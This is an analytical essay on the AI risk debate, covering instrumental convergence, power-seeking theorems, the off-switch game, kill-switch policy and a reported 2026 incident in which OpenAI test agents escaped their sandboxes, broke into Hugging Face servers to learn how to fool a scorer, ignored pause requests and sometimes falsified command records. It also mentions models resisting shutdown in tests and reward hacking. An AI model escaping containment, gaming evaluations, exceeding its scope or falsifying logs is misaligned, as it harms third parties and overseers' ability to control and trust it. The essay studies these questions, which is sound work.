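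LeCun gave five replies. He wrote that once the robot has brought the coffee, its self-preservation instinct disappears and you can turn it off. He said one would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent machine open-ended objectives without safeguard terms, and rather incompetent not to have a way of adding new terms later. He also argued that even a superintelligent machine is vulnerable to physical attack, and that a second machine with similar computing resources, designed solely to neutralize the first, would win.

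These replies do much better on the three-part test than the essay. The essay attributes the fear of "power-hungry robots" to people in general, and its rebuttal of the claim about instinct fails against the claim about useful subgoals. In the thread, LeCun restates Russell's claim accurately and disputes it. A later section covers whether he misstates it elsewhere.

LeCun is correct that a robot with one cup of coffee to fetch has no further use for its own survival once it has fetched it. But the robot decides what to do about the switch before it fetches the cup, and a robot whose job is to keep an office supplied with coffee never finishes. LeCun also remarked that instrumental subgoals are much weaker drives than hardwired ones. The calculation partly supports him, since the robot's survival is worth only 0.09 to it, and a modest penalty outweighs that. Unlike a fixed instinct, though,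 the robot's interest in surviving grows with the value of its task.

A safeguard term is the penalty *h*, so LeCun and Russell agree on the arithmetic. They disagree about whether designers can write terms that cover every case. Zador inadvertently illustrated the issue when he suggested that an omnipotent robot would not need to kill anybody, since it could put an impenetrable force field around its off switch. Russell answered that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he is trying to avoid.

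Suppose the designers set an enormous penalty on harming the person who controls the switch. The penalty does not apply to shields, so if building one lowers the robot's score by 0.02, the robot still gets 0.98, which is more than 0.90. The designers can add a penalty for shields, but each new penalty blocks only the routes that somebody thought of, and the robot might still hide the switch or talk its owner out of using it.

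LeCun's proposal to let people amend a machine's objectives is meant to deal with this, since nobody would have to foresee everything at the start. But the same calculation applies. If there is a 0.1 chance that somebody will rewrite the robot's objective so that it no longer fetches coffee, the robot stands to lose as much as it would from being switched off, and has the same reason to prevent it. LeCun replied to such worries that people will control machines more easily than they control each other, because they can modify a machine's objective directly. That holds as long as the machine cannot stop them or has no reason to.

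Zador's main objection was that switching off the human may not be the optimal solution, because people might retaliate or build "protector robots" to stop the coffee robot. In the calculation, this means that *c* is far above 0.01, and the robot leaves the switch alone whenever *c* is above 0.1. He compared the killer robot to someone who solves X + Y = 4 with X = 642 and Y = −638, which is a valid but unnatural solution. This is a good reason not to fear a feeble robot. But a more capable machine could find easier and safer ways to protect itself, so Zador's objection weakens to the extent that premise 1 comes true.

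The AI researcher Francesca Rossi asked in the thread why anyone would build machines that are not aligned with our values. Russell answered that people do it all the time, citing social media software that maximizes clicks. LeCun said that Facebook had stopped maximizing clickthroughs several years earlier. Russell took this as proof of his point, since the company had put the wrong objective into a very powerful system. LeCun thought the story unremarkable, because side effects had appeared and people had corrected them. The episode supports both readings, because it shows that able engineers do install bad objectives and that they can replace them in a system that does not resist.

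Bengio summarized the dispute as being about whether people can handle misalignment. He thought it reasonable to believe that we will be able to, but not certain. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might accept a 99.9 percent chance of success, while Russell was unwilling to take such an existential risk. He also observed that smarter agents can more easily exploit a faulty objective and that their mistakes do more harm, which leaves less time to react.

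LeCun proposed that equally powerful AI systems could set the objectives, somewhat like the discriminator in a generative adversarial network, which evaluates examples produced by another neural network. Bengio replied that such evaluators tend to be biased, and that optimizing against a fixed one does not work. A learned safeguard may therefore have gaps, just as a handwritten one does.

By the end, LeCun had listed what he and Russell might agree on: nobody can predict all the consequences of a fixed set of incentives, so people must be able to update objectives, must do so whenever bad effects emerge, and should have an easy way to train the details. He still doubted the risk of accidentally building a system that had a bad objective, was impossible to modify, and was powerful enough to threaten everyone. This is a disagreement about premises 2 and 4, and neither man's position depends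 on AI having human-like ambition. LeCun also said that essentially no AI system at the time was autonomous, which was a fair point in 2019. Skeptics can rely on that point much less now that companies deploy agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision.

### Pinker and Russell

Pinker also criticizes versions of the argument that don't assume AI will act like an alpha male. His 2019 chapter distinguishes the fear that machines will seek domination from a newer fear that they will subjugate us by accident while pursuing a goal we gave them. He calls the newer scenarios self-refuting. He argues that they require people gifted enough to design an all-powerful AI, yet idiotic enough to give it control of the universe without testing it. They also require an AI that can rewire brains but makes "elementary blunders of misunderstanding".

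The charge of misunderstanding is hard to reconcile with the rest of the chapter. Pinker insists that being smart is not the same as wanting something, but then says that interpreting a speaker's intentions is part of intelligence. It may well be, but a machine could interpret our intentions perfectly without having them as its goals. Russell makes this reply to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who had raised a similar objection. A machine may know very well that its plan causes problems for people, but those problems are "none of its concern" if its objective leaves them out.

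Pinker's complaint about the designers, which he pressed in the 2020 Future of Life Institute debate, is harder to answer. He pointed out that even stupid artifacts have more than one goal. A car has brakes, a muffler and a catalytic converter as well as an engine. He also disputed the claim that every intelligent system must protect itself. His iPhone does nothing to stop him dropping it into a toilet, and a bee dies when it stings because evolution has programmed it to preserve the colony.

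The iPhone has no plans that a soaking would interrupt, so we can learn little from it about machines that do. The bee that dies when it stings is a better example, because it shows that self-preservation is not an absolute rule. Bostrom and Russell can agree, since on their account survival is only a means to a goal, and a robot that could deliver coffee only by driving off a cliff would do so.

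Russell called the contrast between one goal and many a red herring. However many goals a system has, he said, they add up to a ranking of possible futures, and the question is whether that ranking matches ours. Even an objective with a thousand terms might omit a million others. No list of human values mentions the color of the sky, but many people would be upset if a machine turned it orange with pink stripes. On testing, he pointed out that Intel had tested its Pentium chip on billions of examples and still missed an arithmetic fault.

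Pinker doubted that any of this justified the word "existential". He thought clever people were wasting their talent by worrying about cancer experiments on the whole human race when they could be working on climate change. Russell conceded that he didn't find it "particularly plausible" that superintelligent AI would destroy us, because people would probably get early warnings and either solve the problem or restrict further development. He added that people can't act on a failure mode unless they are allowed to discuss it.

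Each man accused the other of attacking straw men. Russell said that he knew of no serious thinker in the field who believed in a will to dominance, and that Bostrom never meant his paperclip-making AI as a likely way for the human race to end. Pinker answered that he had taken the example of an AI giving people tumors from Russell's own book. He had, but Russell used it to illustrate what goes wrong with an incomplete objective, so refuting the example doesn't refute his reasoning. Russell's protest about dominance was fair up to a point, although Pinker had told him in the same conversation that accidental damage was the more common scenario.

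Pinker later took up the subject in an email discussion that the commentator Richard Hanania published. It grew out of Hanania's argument that greater intelligence brings diminishing returns. Hanania's doubt is about how much a very intelligent machine could accomplish, and it would still need an answer if everyone agreed that the case for AI risk doesn't depend on ambition.

### What the theorems prove

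A robot with one task and one switch might be a special case. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) looked for a general result in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They cite LeCun and Zador, and Pinker, among those who had suggested that the worry is mere anthropomorphism. They use a Markov decision process, a model in which an agent moves from state to state by choosing actions. A reward function gives each state a number, and an optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that earns as much reward as possible.

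Turner and colleagues define the power of a state *s* as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

*V*\*(*s*) is the most reward the agent can collect starting from *s*, with later rewards discounted. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*), the reward for starting in *s*, because the agent has no control over it. The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1, and a higher value gives more weight to the future. E is the average over reward functions.

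Suppose the reward in each state is a random number between 0 and 1. A dead end, such as being switched off, has a power of 1/2, because the agent has to accept that state's reward. If the agent can stay where it is or move to one other state and settle there, its power is 2/3, the average of the larger of two random numbers. With a choice of nine states to settle in, its power would be 9/10.

The same reasoning explains why reward functions tend to favor staying switched on. If a patient agent must end up either switched off or in one of nine other states, and the rewards are random, being switched off is best only one time in ten. Each reward function that favors the off state can be turned into nine that favor staying on, by swapping the off state's reward with that of each other state. Turner and colleagues prove general versions of this for environments with certain symmetries, including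 many where someone can shut the agent down. In those environments, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open.

This result directly answers the claim that only a creature with human instincts would seek power, but it is narrower than it sounds. "Seeking power" can mean no more than staying alive with a few options left, which is far short of conquest. "Most reward functions" means most of the mathematically possible ones, and engineers do not choose objectives at random. Turner and colleagues also note that if the only reward is for reaching the dead end, then the dead end has the most power.

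The theorems also describe optimal policies, and Turner and colleagues left extending them to the policies that real systems learn for future work. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) partly does this, with a theorem that extends the power-seeking results to policies that fall short of the optimum by up to a fixed amount.

Language models are even further from meeting the theorems' assumptions. Developers train them to predict text and then to give answers that score well, and nobody has shown that the resulting models are close to optimal for any reward function over states of the world. The theorems therefore do not establish whether a trained language model will seek power, and researchers can find that out only by testing the models.

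### From useful to catastrophic

Philosophers have questioned the inference that an agent will do what is useful to it. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper that itself relies on instrumental convergence, summarizes a criticism by the philosopher Gallow. Gallow argues that an agent whose basic desires are picked at random would be biased toward certain choices but not guaranteed to make them. This is a reason to avoid words like "inevitably", but it leaves open how strong the bias is.

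Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that proponents often run together:

1. Power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
2. A wide range of agents are likely to pursue power.
3. They are likely to pursue it to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity.

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts that money would help with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Most people seek some money, few would rob a bank to get it, and hardly anyone seeks control of the whole world. He argues that a catastrophe requires AI to seek control of the whole world, but the usual arguments support only the claim that it would seek some resources.

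The coffee robot fits his analysis well. The calculation gives the robot a reason to disable one switch. After that it will almost certainly deliver the coffee, so conquering the planet could improve its prospects only slightly and would carry a penalty much larger than 0.01. To get from this example to a catastrophe, a proponent has to add a goal that is much larger or never finished, and a machine for which taking control carries little penalty. Thorstad's scruples about the bank play the same role as the penalty *h*. He expects advanced systems to have such scruples, while Russell expects those scruples to have gaps.

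Thorstad accepts that training goes wrong, and he describes two cases. Researchers rewarded one agent for reducing the number of unwatered tomatoes it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Another agent had learned to open chests with keys, but began collecting keys and ignoring the chests. He says these systems are very simple, however, and their errors are far smaller than the argument needs. A machine can be misaligned without being a cause for concern, for example if it values green tea slightly too much.

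He thinks language models are less prone to such errors because they understand what people mean. He told GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it listed sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would consider giving every living person tumors to speed up the research, it refused, for the right moral reasons. This is a fair reply to anyone who takes Russell's example as a forecast about chatbots. But it is weak evidence about what a model would do with real power, because a model's answers about its conduct may not match its actions. Those answers can also change with further training, since GPT-4o suggested enslaving humanity after Betley's team trained it on insecure code.

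*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defends what it calls an important kernel of truth in instrumental convergence, but not the whole case for catastrophe. In many situations, no option clearly gives an agent more power than another, so instrumental convergence can't be used to predict what the agent will do. It is more useful for prediction when an agent has a chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. If that is right, the modest ambitions of today's systems are poor evidence about later ones, because no current system has had such a chance. For the same reason, proponents of the risk argument have no example of a system taking one.

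## Could a dangerous AI simply be unplugged?

Cutting the power stops any computer, and the companies that run today's AI systems can all do the equivalent. But the reply "we could just unplug it" also depends on people knowing when to do so and being willing to. In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into another company's computers. OpenAI had the means to stop them and eventually did, but nobody there connected its agents with the break-in until a week after it had ended.

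### From Turing to Briggs

People have suggested switching off dangerous machines for about as long as they have worried about them. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quotes a 1951 radio address in which Turing imagined keeping machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". He thought that even then we should "feel greatly humbled".

Others have found more comfort in the idea that a dangerous AI could be stopped. The statistician William Briggs, in *AI Is Driving Many Crazy*, told worried readers in 2026 that AI is "just computer models, hooked to the wall by cords that can be unplugged". Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) quotes President Trump as saying that we "always have something to stop them". Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, was more careful at the American Museum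 of Natural History's *2026 Isaac Asimov Memorial Debate* (2026). He said that superintelligence, if it ever occurred, "can be contained", and he expects other AI systems to control it.

The debate's host, the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, has moved the other way. InformationWeek's *DOS Won't Hunt* describes an earlier conference keynote in which he dismissed the idea of mechanized AI overlords. By the end of the 2026 debate, he agreed with Nate Soares that AI surpassing all human intelligence "is lethal" and wanted a treaty against building it. This is at least a change of emphasis, though someone could reject the overlords of fiction and still want the treaty. A treaty also relies less on off switches, because it aims to keep such AI from being built.

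Briggs quotes people who told him that only a solar flare could stop AI, and he paraphrases others as insisting that unplugging it would be "Impossible!" He was responding to real people, so these are weak men rather than hollow men. Premise 4 of the AI risk argument is only that people may fail to notice a problem, or to correct it, in time. That could happen even with a machine that anyone could unplug.

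### The off-switch game

The coffee robot in the previous section disables its switch because being switched off can only interfere with its goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues at Berkeley, including Stuart Russell, asked whether a robot designed differently would have an incentive to leave the switch alone. In their model, a robot is considering an action whose value to a human is *U*. The robot aims to do what is best for the human, but it doesn't know *U*. It can act immediately, bypassing the switch, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also defer to the human by announcing the action and waiting for the human to either allow it or press the switch.

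Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. If the human judges perfectly, the three options have these expected values:

- Act at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2
- Switch itself off: 0
- Defer: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Deferring wins because the human allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad. The robot's incentive to defer, written Δ, is the gain over its best alternative:

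Δ = E[π(*U*) × *U*] − max(E[*U*], 0)

Here π(*U*) is the chance that the human lets an action of value *U* go ahead. In the example, Δ is 6 − 0 = 6. The robot treats a press of the switch as evidence that it was about to do something bad, so it has no reason to prevent the press. If lightning triggered the switch, the robot would have no such evidence. If the human pressed the switch at random half the time, deferring would be worth −1, and the robot would do better to switch itself off.

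The result depends on both the robot's uncertainty and the human's judgment. A robot that is certain an action is worth +10 gets 10 by acting. If it defers to a human who wrongly stops it one time in five, it gets 8 on average, so it bypasses the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot with no doubt about what the human wants will defer only to a perfectly rational human. They also note that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer its passenger an off switch.

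The cases in between are less tidy. In this table, the fallible human makes the wrong decision one time in five, whether the action is good or bad:

| Robot's belief that the action is worth +10 rather than −20 | Act | Defer to a perfect human | Defer to a fallible human | Choice with the fallible human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 percent | −2 | 6 | 3.2 | Defer |
| 95 percent | 8.5 | 9.5 | 7.4 | Act |
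| 100 percent | 10 | 10 | 8 | Act |

A robot that is 95 percent sure would defer only to someone who errs less than about 10 percent of the time. The fixed error rate is a simplification, because in the original model the human errs more often when little is at stake.

The model's first assumption, that the robot wants what is best for the human, is the easiest to challenge. A misaligned machine, by definition, doesn't meet it, so the game gives no reason to expect that a machine built some other way would accept being switched off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues present the game as a case for designing machines with a suitable amount of uncertainty about their objectives. They contrast this with earlier work by Soares and others, who tried to add a willingness to be shut down to an existing objective. At best, the resulting robot was indifferent between disabling its switch and switching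 itself off.

Uncertainty also tends to shrink as a machine learns. In the model, the robot's incentive to defer falls to zero as its uncertainty does, even if it has become certain of something false, which is when people would most need to switch it off.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) makes another assumption explicit, that the human knows the value of the action and the robot doesn't. Real supervisors often can't tell whether a complicated plan is good, and sometimes don't know that a plan exists. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their model also leaves out deception, interactions over time, and groups of people and machines, all of which mattered in July 2026.

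Today's language models were not built to play this game, and some have resisted being shut down in tests, as Komando (2026) reports in *"We'll just unplug it" isn't a plan*. Critics dispute how much the tests show about ordinary use, because researchers often contrive the situations to put models under pressure, and because several models complied with shutdown.

### The Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face is an online platform where people share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI was using the ExploitGym benchmark to measure how well its models could hack. Each task required an agent (a copy of a model working by itself with software tools) to break into a program and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to see what the models could do. It ran the agents in sandboxes, which were supposed to cut them off from the internet and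 from each other.

The agents got out through Artifactory, a service that supplied them with software packages. Most of them were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, although GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. The main dates come from the technical report that OpenAI published in August:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 27 | A security tool raises an alarm about the agents, and on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
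| July 5 | After an outage, OpenAI finds that agents have taken over Artifactory and takes it offline |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| July 8 | Agents reach the internet again |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| July 19 | A new alarm leads OpenAI to investigate |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and begins containing them |
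| July 23 | OpenAI reports all work using that family of models shut down |
| July 25 | OpenAI stops training and running the model |
| July 29 | OpenAI finds a leftover version from the same family and shuts it down |

The first claim, that a switch exists, held up fairly well, since the models ran on OpenAI's computers and OpenAI could stop them. But stopping them took many steps. In the first hours of July 20, responders removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created, disabled 311 software repositories the agents had used to exchange messages, and shut down six software containers. They then had to rebuild a whole cluster of machines. The leftover version kept running for six days after the supposed shutdown, although OpenAI says it had little traffic.

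OpenAI did much worse at knowing when to use the switch. It took its first containment measures nine days after the attack on Hugging Face began and a week after it ended. On July 17 the company had contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer, to find out whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI learned of its own role in the attack when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials it had found, and discovered that Hugging Face had already canceled them in response to the break-in.

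In late May, an internal team had already seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the people who handled the July 5 outage didn't recognize the significance of those messages. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) more bluntly describes a failure to act on several warnings. Either way, some people at OpenAI had relevant evidence weeks before the attack, and the people with the authority to stop the tests didn't understand it.

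People aren't always willing to switch off an AI that misbehaves. On June 27, staff knew that agents were behaving oddly and chose to let them continue. Even when a system is switched off, this achieves little if its owners restart it before they understand what went wrong. On July 5, OpenAI took Artifactory offline, which also wiped the agents' messages. It restarted the tests two days later, and a day after that the agents had found a new way to talk to each other and reach the internet.

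Once OpenAI understood what was happening, it stopped training the model, locked away its weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), and delayed the training of its most advanced systems. This is good evidence for the skeptics, because a company under commercial pressure stopped a dangerous system and accepted some delay to its main work. OpenAI also maintains that the safeguards on its public products, which it had deliberately left out of the tests, would have detected the agents' behavior.

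The incident was not a loss of control in the sense of the AI risk argument, because people could still stop the agents, but it did some harm. The agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied private code and data. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling one small part of a server to having administrator access across several clusters. Nine days is a very long time by comparison. Skeptics can fairly say that OpenAI will respond faster next time, and proponents that a more capable system might do more in its first 13 hours.

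### Did the agents only do as they were told?

Several skeptics think the story has been misread. Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity, said in Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, "It was asked to do something, and it did it." Oli Buckley, another cybersecurity professor, whom Haggstrom quotes in *Going rogue*, blames people for creating a test "where success was measured by achieving an objective". The computer scientist Cal Newport sees no rogue agent or surprising new ability. He argues that hacking systems are supposed to get around restrictions, and that the real problem was OpenAI's "sloppiness".

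The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Early accounts, such as Fortune (2026), described them instead as looking for the test answers in Hugging Face's datasets. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later investigated with Redwood Research, a safety research group. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had used an unauthorized message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. Within hours they had worked out how to generate the flags, but they believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them.

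OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without leaving the test environment. This finding is tentative because the investigators had six days at OpenAI to review over a thousand very long transcripts, and they delegated much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

Woodward and Newport are right that nothing here requires malice, and proponents of the AI risk argument don't claim otherwise. OpenAI had told the agents to break into a particular program through a particular weakness, but the agents broke into another company instead. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organization Apollo Research, told Scientific American that hacking another company was "definitely on the list of not okay" ways to finish the task. One agent noted in its written reasoning that it was attacking a third party, "potentially outside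 intended scope", and carried on.

In *The Hugging Face Incident*, on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander grants that the AI was in some sense only doing what it was told, but he thinks this misses the point. His reply is sound on premise 2, because a system that enters somebody else's servers while following the letter of its instructions is pursuing something its makers didn't intend. But the agents got in each other's way, ignored each other's requests to pause, and were trying to get a passing grade, so it would be a mistake to treat them as a single mind with a plan of conquest.

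The incident also provides little support for the idea that AI will resist being switched off. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) does not list avoiding shutdown among the agents' motives. Some agents deliberately ended their own runs so that the others could see how the scorer reacted. This fits the view that survival matters to a machine only as a means to something else, since the agents sometimes found it more useful to give it up.

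Another finding matters more for the unplugging rebuttal, because people rely on records of a system's actions when they decide whether to switch it off. The agents researched ways to falsify these records, and in about 7 percent of the transcripts they made a command appear to do something it hadn't done. The fakes were small and easy to spot, and the agents only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people.

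Heidy Khlaaf, a skeptic and former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, argues that basic engineering practices would have prevented the incident, and that talk of autonomous machines helps OpenAI avoid responsibility and advertise its products. She may well be right about both, but neither point shows that a dangerous AI could simply be unplugged. If a leading AI company neglects these practices, it is harder to assume that someone will notice the next problem in time.

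### The cost of switching off

Briggs has a better argument than the one about cords. He points out that computer systems fail all the time, including air traffic control and SWIFT, the network banks use to send money abroad, and that society copes. He says switching off AI would cause "temporary delays in some things". This is a fair answer to the claim, which he had evidently heard, that civilization would collapse within hours of a shutdown.

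However, an outage ends when engineers restore the system, while a dangerous AI would have to stay off until somebody had made it safe or replaced it. Keeping it off could be easy or very disruptive, depending on what people had come to use it for. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report for the research organization RAND, warns that failures could spread widely as essential services come to depend on AI. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), also for RAND, argues for treating resilience as a core part of national AI strategy. If governments and companies follow that advice by keeping backups and staff who can work without AI, Briggs's answer becomes stronger.

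The effect of dependence is easy to express. Suppose that switching a system off costs *C*, that there is a probability *q* that the alarm is real, and that a real problem left alone would do harm *H*. Switching off is worthwhile when

*q* × *H* > *C*

Suppose stopping a dangerous AI would prevent 100 units of harm. If stopping an internal test would do 1 unit of harm, people should stop it whenever the chance of real trouble is above 1 percent. If the same model also runs payments and hospital records, and stopping it would do 30 units of harm, they should wait until the chance is above 30 percent. Early warnings are rarely clear enough to put the chance that high. On June 27, OpenAI's responders had seen only unusual network activity and agents using a software service as a message board.

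By this measure, the Hugging Face incident was an easy test of OpenAI's willingness to switch a model off. Only a small number of its staff used the main model, and no customer lost anything when it went off. Other training was delayed, but OpenAI accepted the delay after a public embarrassment, when *q* was no longer in doubt. The incident is weak evidence of how the company would respond to an ambiguous warning in a product that millions of people use every day.

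Competition adds to *C*. According to Financial Times reporting that Newport cites, OpenAI was trying to catch up with Anthropic, trained its models in "increasingly aggressive" ways, and had been warned that a hacking incident might result. Newport reasonably takes this as evidence of recklessness, but proponents of the AI risk argument predict such recklessness. When critics told Briggs that China would win the AI race if America slowed down, he asked, "Race to where? To their doom?" That is a good question, but companies and governments that believe they are in a race may still hesitate to stop.

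### Systems that run in many places

Axios points out that powerful AI systems run across many machines, so "There's no single plug to pull," whereas Briggs pictures a computer with a cord. This makes shutdown harder but not impossible, since a company can stop all of its own machines. Stopping an AI that has copied itself onto other people's computers would be more difficult. The July agents ran scripts on Hugging Face's servers, but that is much less than setting up independent copies of themselves around the world.

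RAND's *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three extreme measures governments could take: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a shutdown of the global internet, and a specialized AI to counter the rogue one. A pulse strong enough to disable data centers would also disable much else that people need, and many hospitals and banks would struggle without the internet. The specialized AI resembles the defensive machine LeCun proposed in 2016, and it would work only if people could trust it and it defeated the rogue AI.

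In another exercise, RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants played senior American officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. One of their main needs was to find out who or what was responsible. OpenAI and Hugging Face also had trouble working this out in July, even though the attack was from one company's computers on the other's and both companies were willing to cooperate.

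None of this shows that a system could spread in this way. Some skeptics argue that people would have many chances to intervene before one became so powerful, as a later section discusses. But there is little planning for what to do if they are wrong. Gruetzemacher (2026) notes that much research addresses how to prevent loss of control, while very little addresses what to do afterward. He proposes a framework for containing and neutralizing the system and for preparing infrastructure to withstand it.

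Companies and legislators have started with the more manageable task of making sure developers can stop their own models. OpenAI told Axios that it is aiming for "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", with one AI monitoring the written reasoning of others. This addresses the slow response in the July incident, since OpenAI's staff took days and software can respond in seconds. The monitor must also rarely miss real trouble, without raising so many false alarms that staff ignore it or turn it off.

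In Congress, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran have introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require leading AI companies to maintain the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their advanced models in an emergency, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. Lieu also wants the federal government to have clear authority to order a shutdown. The "switch" would be a set of technical processes that the company disables or throttles, according to DW. The bill deals with whether a switch exists and who may use it. Moran's separate AI Incident Reporting Act is closer to the problem of knowing when to use it. That act would give developers seven days to report a security breach, though the agents' attack on Hugging Face lasted only three days.

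## Does the concern come from films?

Stories about machines overthrowing their makers are older than the AI risk argument, and some of the first researchers to make the argument mentioned them. The films that skeptics usually blame came after that early work. This history doesn't show whether the argument is right, since an idea from a novel can turn out to be true. But skeptics who call the worry "science fiction" often mean that it has no more evidence behind it than a film plot, which is a much more serious objection than saying the idea came from fiction.

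### Two meanings of "sci-fi"

In October 2023 LeCun told the *Financial Times* that the fear of AI wiping out the human race was "preposterous". He also said that films like *The Terminator* had conditioned people to see superintelligent AI as a threat, according to Business Insider's *You're wrongly conditioned by sci-fi to believe robots want to kill humans* (2023). The remark about films is the reporter's paraphrase, but it fits the title of LeCun's 2019 essay, "Don't Fear the Terminator". In June 2023 he gave another explanation that didn't mention films, calling the idea of an AI takeover "a projection of human nature on machines" (Taylor, 2023, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*).

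Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the cybersecurity firm SentinelOne, sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council. In 2026 he told Gulf News (*Inside the fierce debate over whether AI could truly spell humanity's end*) that the doomsday arguments are "sci-fi" and "enticing to a certain childish style of thinking". He complained that they "don't really hold water" and that AI companies find them useful for recruiting, but he did not say that anyone had taken them from a film.

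LeCun's claim is about where the fear came from, while Guerrero-Saade's is about whether anything supports it. A BBC article quoted in Slow Boring's *The case for Terminator analogies* conflates the two by comparing *The Terminator* to *Jaws*, which gave many people a mistaken idea of sharks. But we know that *Jaws* exaggerates because people count shark attacks. Films have also drawn attention to a real danger, that of asteroids. Skluug, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who thinks *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* helped win political support for asteroid preparedness. In both cases, we learn how big the danger is by studying sharks or asteroids, and the films aren't evidence either way.

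The origin of a belief can still be a reason to distrust someone's confidence in it. Carlsmith's 5 percent rests on his own judgments about six premises. A person who has watched many films about robot uprisings may rate each premise too likely because it is easy to imagine, while someone who has learned to laugh at killer robots may rate it too unlikely. These possible biases are reasons to treat such estimates with caution, but not to think that any particular premise is false.

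Guerrero-Saade's objection is harder to answer, because proponents have trouble saying how the catastrophe would happen. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic because he thought it and its competitors were acting irresponsibly, wrote that it is "very difficult to convey specific scenarios". Gulf News describes several. For its nuclear scenario, it cites a RAND report that concluded AI could not "at present" cause the use of nuclear weapons, because command systems have strict safeguards. RAND added that this could change if militaries put AI into the decision chain or if AI gained unauthorized access. In RAND's scenario of an engineered disease, people oversee and carry out the attack, so it is misuse rather than misalignment.

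Proponents can reply that the AI risk argument doesn't depend on any one scenario. Bostrom said that we can predict what capable agents will tend to seek, but not the plan they will follow. This is reasonable, since a novice can predict that a grandmaster will win without knowing the moves. But the novice has seen grandmasters win, and nobody has seen an AI take control of a country. Guerrero-Saade's claim is therefore well supported for the end of the story, where an AI takes control, but weaker if he means the whole story, because researchers have observed AI systems pursuing things their makers did not intend.

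### What came first

In a 1951 talk, Turing said to expect machines to take control, and he compared the prospect to Samuel Butler's *Erewhon*, an 1872 satirical novel whose characters destroy their machines for fear of being supplanted. He also gave his own reason, that machines able to learn would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other.

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, published "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation" in *Science* in 1960. He warned that if we start a machine we cannot effectively interfere with, we had better be sure that its purpose is the one we really want. This is very close to premises 2 and 4. Wiener illustrated the warning with the sorcerer's apprentice, whose enchanted broom keeps fetching water until it nearly drowns him. But his evidence was a checkers program that had learned to beat its programmer,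 Arthur Samuel. Samuel replied in the same journal that a machine has no will and that only what people put into it comes out. So skeptics were making one of their main objections decades before *The Terminator*.

The statistician I. J. Good added the idea of runaway improvement in 1965. He wrote that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual task could design even better machines, so it would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Good found it curious that people so seldom made this point outside science fiction, and wrote that "it is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously."

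All three wrote before *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), *The Terminator* (1984) and *The Matrix* (1999), so those films can't have given them the idea. A skeptic could still claim that the idea came from fiction in general, and this is at least partly true. In Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, which introduced the word "robot", the robots wipe out nearly all of humanity, and the 1927 film *Metropolis* features a sinister robot.

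Influence also ran from research to fiction. Good advised Stanley Kubrick on *2001*, in which the computer HAL kills most of a spaceship's crew. Vernor Vinge, who popularized the idea of a technological "singularity" in the 1990s, was a mathematician and science fiction novelist. More recently, a group of forecasters wrote *AI 2027*, a story about an AI catastrophe, as a serious forecast. Because the same people sometimes worked on both research and fiction, it is hard to say which borrowed from the other.

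### How close *The Terminator* comes

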